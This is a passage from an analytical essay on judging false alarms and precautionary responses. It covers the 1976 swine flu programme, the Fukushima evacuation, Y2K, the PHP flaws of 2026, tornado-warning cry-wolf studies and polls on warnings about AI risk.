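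The March decision to make the vaccine was therefore sound but unlucky. Deciding at the same time to inject it was a mistake. Only manufacturing was urgent, because the makers were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs in which they grew vaccine. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have made the two decisions separately. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the programme three times before stopping it. But nobody had written down what would count as a reason to stop, so until the paralysis cases appeared, officials concluded each time that a pandemic was still possible.

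### The evacuation of Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within about a day the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. Others left on their own or under later orders, and Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees* puts the total at about 160,000 in May 2012.

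The evacuation was dangerous for frail people. More than 50 hospital patients died during it or soon after. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues (2013) followed the residents of nursing homes in one city near the plant and found that their death rate after evacuation was 2.7 times as high as before. The increase varied greatly between homes, which suggests that the quality of care during and after the move mattered a great deal.

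Japan certifies some deaths as "disaster-related" when people survived the earthquake and tsunami but died later from causes such as exhaustion or interrupted treatment. Japan's Reconstruction Agency (2026) counts 2,350 in Fukushima Prefecture up to the end of 2025, and 90 percent of them were over 65. Not all of these deaths were due to the nuclear accident. Neighbouring Miyagi, where the tsunami killed about six times as many people, had 932 disaster-related deaths. At Miyagi's ratio of later deaths to tsunami deaths, Fukushima would have had about 155. That leaves roughly 2,200 linked to the accident, though some of those people would have suffered from closed hospitals and departing doctors even without an evacuation order.

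The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation reported in 2021 that it knew of no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation, and that any future increase in cancer would probably be too small to detect. But residents' doses were low partly because they had left, so the 2,200 deaths from the response should be compared with the radiation deaths that the evacuation prevented. *Worldwide health effects of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident* (Ten Hoeve and Jacobson, 2012) puts that number at 245 at most, assuming that even tiny doses cause some cancers, which may overstate the harm. Even on that highest figure, the response caused about nine deaths for each one it prevented.

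Officials did not have these figures on 12 March 2011. Reactors were still exploding, and the wind that carried most of the fallout out to sea could have blown inland. Later that month the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave. Given that danger, it was reasonable to evacuate healthy people quickly, much as it was reasonable to make the vaccine in 1976. But moving frail patients without doctors or a place to take them was unreasonable, because they could have sheltered indoors for some days while staff arranged the move.

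The length of the evacuation is also hard to defend. A British team led by the risk researcher Philip Thomas estimated in 2017 that staying would have shortened life expectancy in the worst-affected towns by less than three months on average, and found little reason to relocate anyone permanently because of radiation. That is still a real loss, and parents of small children might reasonably refuse it. But returning becomes harder with every year away. Asia News Network's *Reopened municipalities in Japan's Fukushima lure new residents* (2026) reports that 11 evacuated municipalities together have about 18,000 residents, a fifth of the number before the disaster.

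### Closing reactors

Japan shut down its other reactors after the Fukushima accident and burned more imported fuel. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. The price explanation is open to dispute, because the government was also urging people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka) found that this campaign raised deaths on very hot days as people used less air conditioning. In both studies, the harm came from how Japan handled the shortage. Subsidised power for old people might have prevented much of it, but a government that closes its reactors in a hurry has little time to arrange that.

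Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 and more later. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imported electricity mostly filled the gap. An early version of their paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mainly from about 1,100 extra deaths a year caused by air pollution. The version published in 2022 put it at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

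The estimate was halved, which suggests it is imprecise. It also depends on what Germany would have done otherwise. If the government built wind and solar power faster because it was giving up nuclear power, the closures did less harm than the study implies. Hansen and Tickner would also count radioactive waste, which people who say the fear of nuclear power is excessive tend to leave out.

The world had two major reactor accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 15,000 reactor-years up to 2011. At that rate, ten reactors would have an accident about once in 750 years. If an accident cost €500 billion, closing them would avoid about €0.7 billion a year in expected accident costs, well below even the lower estimate of what the closures cost. If German reactors were as dangerous as the average, an accident would have to cost more than €2 trillion to justify closing them before the coal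 plants.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them.

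Scientists matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms. Scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in 1976.

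Evidence soon supported relaxing the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research. Specialists concluded in 1977 that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium could not easily become an epidemic germ. Researchers then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. The NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. The NIH could change the rules easily because they were conditions on its grants, not an act of Congress.

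The precautions hampered research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to work in a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, Britain's centre for research on chemical and biological weapons. The mouse experiment also had to wait for a sealed laboratory, which delayed the evidence on whether the rules were necessary. James Watson, who discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick and had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole response as an overreaction.

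Other critics thought the scientists had been too easy on themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that commercial pressure and competition between countries, as well as evidence, helped to loosen the rules. She may well be right about the motives, since people who wanted to do the experiments were judging their safety. But scientists have since done vast numbers of these experiments under the looser rules without causing a known epidemic, so loosening the rules was probably correct whatever the motives.

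### Building in a way back

Asilomar's rules were easier to correct than Ford's vaccination programme because they set several levels of restriction, so officials could relax the rules for one kind of experiment and keep the rest. Vaccination and evacuation allow fewer levels, but governments can still prepare for them without carrying them out. In 1976, stockpiling the vaccine without giving it to people would have saved little money, since most of the budget was for the vaccine itself. It would have prevented the injuries, but with some risk of vaccinating too late if an epidemic came.

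A stockpile also needs a trigger for releasing it. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer and Millar list mistaken laboratory reports of the virus from Washington, Boston, Virginia and Taiwan, so a rule that released the stockpile after any single report would have been triggered falsely four times. Even without a formal trigger, a false alarm had a large effect. In August 1976 a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and many suspected swine flu. Laboratory tests ruled out flu within days, but Neustadt and Fineberg think that without the scare Congress might never have passed the law that accepted liability for the vaccine.

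When an emergency measure has an expiry date, someone has to decide again whether to keep it. Germany closed its oldest reactors in March 2011, officially for three months. During those months a technical commission reported that German reactors were sturdier than Fukushima's in several respects, while an ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. The government made the closures permanent. The expiry date worked as intended, since the government had to decide again with more evidence, but it could not ensure that the government gave that evidence more weight than voters' fears. Evacuation orders should expire early, while people still have homes and jobs to go back to.

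None of this helps if the threat moves faster than the response. That was the best argument against the stockpile, and officials could have tested it. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking an army logistics officer how to vaccinate the country in two to four weeks, but nobody followed up on the suggestion.

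## Judging an alarm after nothing happened

Nobody can credit the 1976 vaccinations with preventing an epidemic, because the virus had vanished from Fort Dix eight months before the first injection. Most preparations are harder to judge, because when nothing happens, the threat may have been imaginary or the preparations may have worked. The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention makes a threat look as if it had never been real. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster*, a blog post about the year 2000 computer bug, notes that inadequate preparations are obvious afterwards, as they were after Hurricane Katrina, but that an overblown response and a successful one look much the same.

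Suppose a threat has a 50 percent chance of being real, everyone prepares, and preparation prevents the harm 95 percent of the time. People are certain to escape harm if the threat is imaginary and 95 percent likely to escape it if the threat is real, so a quiet outcome should lower the probability that the threat was real only from 50 to 49 percent. Now suppose some people didn't prepare and had only a 5 percent chance of escaping harm if the threat was real. If they are unharmed too, the probability falls below 5 percent. This holds only if other people's preparations didn't protect them, and people still disagree about whether that was true of Y2K.

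### The date fault and the forecasts

To save memory, programmers from the 1960s onwards often stored a year as two digits, so that 1995 became 95. In 1999 a program could calculate the age of a 1995 loan by subtracting 95 from 99. In 2000 it would subtract 95 from 0 and get minus 95 years. The Conversation describes the usual repairs. Programmers stored all four digits where there was room. Elsewhere they made the program read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999, which only postpones the problem. If the fault was in a chip, somebody had to replace the hardware.

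Peter de Jager, who campaigned for repairs, wrote in 1993 that "we're accelerating toward disaster". Slate reports that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan warned President Clinton in 1996 that the economy might spiral out of control. The worst forecasts assumed that lifts, aircraft and power stations contained chips that would stop working when the date changed, and that failures would spread between systems. According to eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K*, Ed Yourdon's book *Time Bomb 2000* popularised the idea that the failure rates of connected systems add up until widespread failure is inevitable. If 100 systems each have a 10 percent chance of failing, it is nearly certain that at least one will fail. But on average ten would fail, and a collapse would happen only if those ten brought down the other ninety.

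Estimates of the worldwide cost of preparing for Y2K run from about $300 billion, in The Conversation, to $500 billion. Cringely (2009), in *Remembering Y2K*, puts US spending at $50 billion to $100 billion and thinks organisations would have spent about half of that on computing anyway. He says computer departments used the bug to buy equipment their bosses would never otherwise have approved. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, could not imagine many firms doing this. Nobody audited the spending well enough to settle the matter.

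### The case that most of the money was wasted

The economist John Quiggin, who with Simon Grant defended caution about poorly understood technologies, was sceptical of the Y2K alarm. He published his doubts in September 1999, so he wasn't relying on hindsight. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) argues that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted.

His main evidence is what happened to people who did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. That November a British campaign body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments announced plans to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Italy was fine when the date changed. Small businesses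 and schools that had done nothing also reopened in January with few problems.

Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear by the middle of 1999. Many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year, so their accounting programs were handling the new dates. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

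That argument is good for accounts and payrolls, which use future dates, but weak for equipment that uses only today's date and would not have to handle the year 2000 until it began. For such equipment, Quiggin argued instead that a lift that needed the right date to work would stop whenever somebody replaced its battery and reset its clock, so engineers had good reason not to build lifts that way.

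### Why hardly anyone argued for spending less

Quiggin blames the scare on incentives inside organisations. He doesn't think consultants invented it to make money, though they profited from it. Suppose checking a system costs $100,000 and would prevent a $1 million failure. The company should pay for the check only if the chance of failure is above 10 percent. But the manager who decides doesn't pay the $100,000, and she may lose her job if she refuses the check and the system fails. So she will order it even if the chance of failure is 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

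If a manager checks everything and nothing fails, she can say that the checks worked, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. The preparedness paradox therefore protects people who overspend. A sceptic inside the company gets little credit for saving money and all the blame for a failure. Quiggin thinks the threat of lawsuits strengthened this bias towards overspending in English-speaking countries, where juries have little sympathy for companies that knowingly ignore a small risk, and he offers this as one reason those countries spent so much more than others.

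*Y2K aftermath* (Guenier, 2000) unintentionally supports part of this account. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, wrote that he knew of no major organisation that had scaled down its project as it learned more. If hundreds of organisations investigate a danger of unknown size, some should find it smaller than they feared. If none of them scaled down, managers probably weren't free to act on good news, although Guenier may not have heard of the exceptions.

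Quiggin suggests officially appointing someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church did with its "devil's advocate", who collected evidence against proposed saints. Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the sixteenth century combined. Quiggin also wants governments to evaluate such programmes afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its project office's 17-page report on the spending did not compare costs and benefits.

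### The case that the repairs worked

Many of the people who did the repairs disagree with Quiggin. A software engineer, commenting under *Y2K*, an essay Quiggin wrote 25 years after the event, recalls finding date faults that would have affected a company that tests samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Samples perish and some tests are urgent, so even a short failure would have left a dangerous backlog. This is one person's memory, but it is specific, and the engineer had told a television interviewer at the time that there would probably be no trouble.

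The best official evidence comes from the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American response. In its final report of March 2000, which Quiggin quotes, the council wrote that more than 70 percent of companies in surveys had had date-related glitches before the new year, and that the public had noticed virtually none of them. The fault was therefore real and widespread, not a hoax as some sceptics claimed, but the failures didn't spread and cause the collapse that others expected. In a later essay, Quiggin writes that the council concluded that "fix on failure", or repairing things only when they break, had been right for small businesses. In the passage he quoted in 2005, however, the council says only that companies could fix most problems without inconveniencing anyone.

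The Conversation argues that the unprepared escaped because suppliers sent repaired software to customers worldwide. Guenier adds that Italy's government and large companies did more than foreigners noticed, and that countries that started early helped the others. He also says that small firms had simpler problems and, while fixing them, could write invoices by hand.

Quiggin answers that if copying other countries' repairs was enough, Australia should have done what Italy did. But somebody had to make the repairs first. Guenier says being first is expensive, and waiting for others to write the software doesn't work if every country waits.

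Suppliers' repairs can explain why little went wrong in some kinds of system but not in others. A supplier could protect all the small firms that used its standard accounting package by repairing the package once. A bank that had written its own programs could not rely on such repairs, though in Italy such programs belonged mostly to the large organisations that Guenier says did act. No supplier in America could repair a chip inside an Italian lift from a distance, yet the lifts kept running, which is good evidence that the fear about chips in everyday equipment was wrong.

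Taskforce 2000's own travel advice also counts against it. In November 1999 it warned that Italy was dangerous, and a few months later its director explained why Italy had been fairly safe. His explanation may be correct, but it would deserve more weight if he had given it before the new year. He also conceded that the near absence of major problems was a sign that the bug might have been a smaller threat than it seemed. Big computer projects usually run late and miss things, so he found it hard to believe that nobody in the developed world had missed anything significant. His concession is stronger evidence than a sceptic's would be, because he had spent years warning about the bug.

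### Fix on failure

The year 2000 date fault was real, but the predicted collapse was a false alarm. The sensible response varied by system, from hospital laboratories to microwave ovens, because it depended on how bad a failure would have been. The figures in this table are invented and based on the assumption that checking a system beforehand prevents its failure.

| System | Cost of checking and repairing beforehand | Loss if it fails | Check beforehand if the chance of failure is above |
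|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital laboratory | $200,000 | $10 million | 2% |
| Large company's payroll | $1 million | $4 million | 25% |
| Small firm's invoices | $5,000 | $6,000 | 83% |
| Office microwave | $50 | $20 | Never |

Australian organisations did check microwaves. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports and had no date-dependent systems, but the official advice still covered its microwave ovens. He persuaded his colleagues to put some of the effort into general risk management. He accepts that critical systems needed checking beforehand, so he disagrees with the programmers mainly about non-critical systems.

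Fix on failure is a poor policy when nobody notices the failure. After the date changed, a computer at a hospital in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. An inquiry reported in 2001 that the error had gone unnoticed until May 2000, and that more than 150 women had received wrong estimates of the risk that their babies had Down's syndrome. Employees, by contrast, complain about a payroll error on payday. So organisations had reason to check even small, cheap programs beforehand if their errors would be hard to spot.

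Fix on failure would also have worked badly if everything had broken on the same morning, because there would have been too few programmers to make the repairs. Quiggin expected failures to be spread over many months because programs start handling the new dates at different times, and the many glitches before the new year suggest he was right.

In a collapse, fixing systems only after they failed would have been useless, because the people and equipment needed for repairs would have been out of action too. World output in 1999 was a little over $30 trillion. If spending $300 billion on preparation would have prevented the loss of a tenth of that output, it was worthwhile at any probability of collapse above about 10 percent. If firms would have spent half the money anyway, the threshold was 5 percent. In 1997, when few people had looked closely at the chips, someone could reasonably have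 thought the risk was that high. By late 1999 that estimate was much harder to justify, and repairing the critical systems would have cost far less than $300 billion anyway.

### Evidence that separates success from false alarm

The people who did nothing provide the most useful evidence, as long as others' preparations could not have protected them, so it helps to work out how such preparations might have done so. They could have protected a small firm through its software supplier, for example, but could hardly have protected a lift.

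Near misses help too, if somebody records what stopped the harm. In August 1999 the counter that GPS satellites use to number the weeks went back to zero smoothly, and Quiggin counted this in his favour. But engineers had prepared for it, as another of his readers pointed out, so on its own it is as ambiguous as the new year itself. The Queensland engineer's near miss is more informative because the laboratory's programmers could say exactly what would have failed, and when. While looking for year 2000 faults, they found a vital file with room for only nine digits in a count of seconds, which would have overflowed in September 2001.

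Published test results would probably have settled most of the argument. A programmer can copy an unrepaired system, set the copy's clock to 1 January 2000 and see what breaks. Many organisations did this, but they used the results to find faults and didn't publish them as evidence of how large the danger was. Suppose ten large organisations had each tested 30 randomly chosen systems before repairing them, and published how many failed and how badly. If one system in 100 had a disastrous fault, a sample of 300 would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A reader who had worked on the repairs told Quiggin that a team could check 100 systems and find nothing, then find a far-reaching fault in the next one. Faults that rare call for a larger sample, and they are a reason to distrust anyone who was reassured by testing only a few systems.

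The last useful kind of evidence is a model of what would happen without a response, written before the outcome is known. Scientists had such models for the ozone layer and could test their chemistry against measurements. Nobody had anything comparable for the bug. John Koskinen, who led the President's Council, said in January 2000 that the world as we knew it would have ended if nobody had done anything more after early 1998. He had long held this view, but it includes no figures to check. Quiggin's forecast that little would happen in unprepared countries could be checked, and it was right.

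### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, released fixes for two flaws that let a stranger run commands on a server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) told everyone who runs PHP to update immediately. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026) explains that researchers had found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team using AI worked out how and told the foundation, which spent months getting fixes to the biggest web hosts before the public announcement.

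Many security specialists expected a wave of break-ins, and some organisations took drastic precautions. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks went offline. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, recalls organisations around the world scrambling to respond and asks whether the industry overreacted. But the wave did not come, although by 26 October one Dutch laboratory's decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 break-in attempts from over 600 addresses. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread success.

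Whittaker, who had expected mass break-ins himself, gives most of the credit to the early repairs and some to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Troy Hunt, who runs a website that tells people whether their data has leaked, doubts in *Weekly Update 527* (2026) that the response explains the lack of mass break-ins. He points out that a huge number of sites have been left unmaintained. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, attackers would have broken into those.

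This is the Italian argument again, and the same reply applies to part of it. If a website abandoned years ago sits on a large host's servers, the host has probably patched PHP. The right comparison is with servers that nobody maintains, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers run outdated versions. Attackers had been trying since 17 October, so they had time to find such servers. The difficulty of the attack therefore probably explains much of the quiet, and the title of Constantin's article suggests that Germany's cybersecurity agency thought so too.

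In a test, a researcher at Perplexity, an AI company, set up decoy servers in a way that made them easier to attack, and attackers broke into them 35 times. The test proves that the flaws are dangerous but not that attackers can reliably break into ordinary servers.

The new year gave people a date after which they could start to relax, but the PHP flaws remain usable on every unrepaired server. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that a security firm found 24 firewalls broken into, mostly on 23 and 24 October, by attackers it believes to be Chinese. Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the American government. On the other 22, the attackers only left themselves a way back in, so a quiet week can hide successful break-ins. The head of another security firm says the firm has an unpublished attack that works on standard servers.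 If criminals develop one too, small firms are the most exposed because they are slower to install repairs, according to a consultant in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026).

The warning about the flaws was right, but the forecast of mass break-ins within days was wrong. Installing the repair usually costs little, so it was worth doing even if an attack was unlikely. Taking a bank offline costs far more and needed better evidence that attackers could get in. The banks could have got some of that evidence by attacking copies of their own servers, much as programmers in 1999 tested systems by setting the date forward to 2000. Investigators could also look for hidden ways back in on a random sample of servers that went unrepaired for weeks, and compare them with servers repaired on the first day.

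## What false alarms do to later warnings

The organisations that rushed to repair PHP in October will get other urgent warnings, and some may take them less seriously because the mass break-ins never came. When false alarms make people respond less to later warnings, it is called the cry-wolf effect. Critics of exaggeration often cite it, because it means that overstating one danger makes it harder to warn people about the next.

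Researchers have measured the effect best for tornadoes. The US National Weather Service issues about 2,000 tornado warnings a year, each lasting less than an hour on average, so it is soon clear whether a tornado came. About three in four are false alarms, which forecasters define as warnings where no tornado touched down in the warned area during the warned period. By the smoke detector principle, most warnings should be false, because half an hour in a basement is a minor inconvenience and a tornado can kill. The high rate therefore doesn't show that forecasters warn too readily. But if false alarms also make people ignore later warnings, they do more harm than the lost half hour.

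### Deaths, memories and behaviour

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings with no tornado). They allowed for differences such as how strong the tornado was and how early the warning came. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more.

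Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, estimated that tornado warnings save about 19 lives a year among people at home, and that about 50 people a year still die there. If the false alarm ratio rose by one standard deviation everywhere, a 12 to 29 percent increase in those deaths would mean another 6 to 15 a year, or between a third and three quarters of the number of lives the warnings save.

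Simmons and Sutter compared places, though, and did not observe whether anybody ignored a warning. Some places may have tornadoes that are hard both to forecast and to see coming, for example at night. Those places could have more false alarms and more deaths even if false alarms did not reduce trust in warnings.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 storms between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. For each 10-point rise in the ratio, the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower. But the ratio did not clearly affect how common people thought false alarms were. About 65 percent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half the warnings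 in most of these areas were false.

Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result, with good reason. Only 11 percent of the households they tried gave an interview. The 804 people interviewed lived in just 17 counties, so the analysis in effect compares 17 false alarm ratios. Some of the counties had just had a violent tornado and two had had none, but the analysis did not control for storm strength.

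Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern states, where most tornado deaths occur. On average, respondents guessed that 39 percent of warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties averaged about 87 percent. The true rate did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who always take shelter remember the times when no tornado came.

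| Study | Evidence | Where more warnings were really false | Where people thought more were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Casualties, 1986 to 2004 | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 people in 17 counties | Less sheltering | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | 4,162 people in 12 states | No clear difference | Slightly more action |

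The survey by Lim and colleagues was probably large enough to detect an effect as big as the one Trainor and colleagues found. But a county in Lim's sample got only about 13 warnings in five years, so its false-alarm ratio is partly due to chance, which would make a smaller effect harder to detect.

The findings can differ because the actual false alarm ratio, people's estimate of it and their response to warnings are three separate things. The Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning turns out to be false, so people estimate the ratio from memory, and they disagree about what counts as a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35 percent described one issued without good reason, and 7 percent described a test or a faulty siren. People may also become slower to take shelter after years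 of uneventful warnings, even if they can't say how many there were.

Behaviour is hard to measure too. Many people first check the television or look at the sky, and go to the basement only when the tornado is a minute or two away. Someone who went slightly too late but survived would still tell a survey that they had acted. So false alarms could lead to more deaths without changing the answers that Lim and colleagues collected.

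People don't seem to resent false alarms much. Lim and colleagues found that relief and gratitude rose when a tornado didn't appear, while anger stayed the same. About 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning, and 38 percent said they would second-guess it. Respondents were guessing how they would behave, and many people would rather not call themselves complacent.

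Together, the studies make a modest cry-wolf effect likely, but its size is very uncertain. Ripberger and colleagues found in a survey, cited by Trainor and colleagues, that missed tornadoes also reduce trust, so forecasters can't avoid the effect simply by warning less often. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives overall by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

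### Warnings with a probability

If a forecaster says four times that a tornado is coming and it comes once, listeners may reasonably feel misled three times. They should expect one tornado in four, on average, if the forecaster instead gives a 25 percent chance each time.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested how false alarms affect responses to later warnings with 354 students who played a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night and leaving a road to freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was above 20 percent. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that sound advice produced false alarms 64 percent of the time, and that adding nine more raised the share to 68 percent. With the added false alarms, the students trusted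 the advice less, followed it less and earned less, though the effect was moderate. Very low false-alarm rates also led to worse decisions, probably because such advice misses some frosts. Giving the students the probability of frost improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students play 100 rounds of a similar game. In one version, they could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. The loss happened about half the time, so it made sense not to pay unless the chance of loss was above 75 percent. When paying was the right choice, students did so 62 percent of the time if they were simply advised to, and 88 percent of the time if they saw the probability instead. Bad advice in earlier rounds made them less willing to break their habit of not paying, especially when the advice came without a probability. In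 a second experiment, explaining beforehand how the advice was calculated did not make up for leaving out the probability.

When the right choice was to carry on as usual, plain advice worked slightly better than a probability (86 against 81 percent). But warnings usually call for unusual action, and in that case the probability helped. In both experiments the probabilities were honest and the players soon learned the outcome, so we can conclude little from them about a warner who inflates the probability.

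Ugarov estimated the value of adding probabilities to real tornado warnings. He asked more than 1,000 people what they would do at home at seven in the evening if they heard various chances of a tornado nearby. In the postal survey, about 60 percent said they would take some precaution at a 20 percent chance, well below the roughly 35 percent that an ordinary warning implies. From these answers, he estimated that warnings with probabilities would save about seven more lives a year and provide a net benefit of $76 million to $139 million a year, on top of the $96 million to $140 million from present warnings. Probabilities would let people with a shelter nearby use it at a low chance and let people with more to interrupt wait for a higher one.

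The estimate depends on people doing what they said they would do in a questionnaire, and on those who look for more information first still taking shelter in time. It leaves out the cost of developing the system. But Ugarov did not count any gain in trust either, so the benefit would be larger if giving probabilities also weakens the cry-wolf effect.

### How far this applies to technology

Technology warnings give people much less to learn from. Ulrich's forecast about German forests was proved wrong only after five years, scientists still disagree about Alar, and nobody heard both warnings from the same source. Few people could estimate, even roughly, how often such warnings are false. They can still conclude, without checking a single case, that experts always exaggerate.

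If a cry-wolf effect exists for technology, it should raise the action threshold. In the earlier example, a false alarm wasted 2, a missed threat gave up a net saving of 78, and the threshold was 2.5 percent. Suppose each false alarm also makes people 1 percentage point less likely to respond to the next real threat of the same kind. That adds 0.78 to what a false alarm wastes and raises the threshold to about 3.4 percent. A 10-point drop would raise it to about 11 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer for technology, so anyone who argues against a warning because it might damage trust is guessing how large the damage would be.

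Jones complains that AI companies cry wolf, assuming that false alarms about technology make people discount later warnings. American polls from 2026 give little support to that assumption. Even after the false alarms about GPT-2 and election deepfakes, 73 percent of people in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 8 in 10 wanted AI kept under human control. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year, though it had been 40 percent in 2023.

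These polls measure how worried people are, not whether they trust the people giving the warnings. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll to mean that most Americans believe AI leaders who say their technology could destroy humanity, but people can fear AI without believing the companies that sell it. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, only 27 percent trust businesses to use AI responsibly. That figure doesn't measure trust in their warnings either, since someone who thinks a company is reckless might readily believe its admission of danger.

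Scientists' warnings may persuade some people more than others. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that opinions about AI were not polarised, but trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party.

These polls can't show whether false alarms have reduced people's response to later warnings, because everyone polled has lived through the same false alarms. An experiment could test this. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants about the alarm over GPT-2, give everyone the same new warning, and compare how many in each half support a precaution.

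A weak response to a warning can have causes other than earlier false alarms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, and suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the threat to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people, who showed more concern when the warnings were about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in which message works, but no obvious interest in this particular answer.

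### Whether AI doom distracts from present harms

Some critics object that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. Both objections assume that concern about one danger reduces concern about another.

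Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI destroying humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how large the harm would be.

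Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose slightly. In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

There was some evidence of distraction in the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of 10. The effect was of borderline statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, so the drop in the second was probably due to chance.

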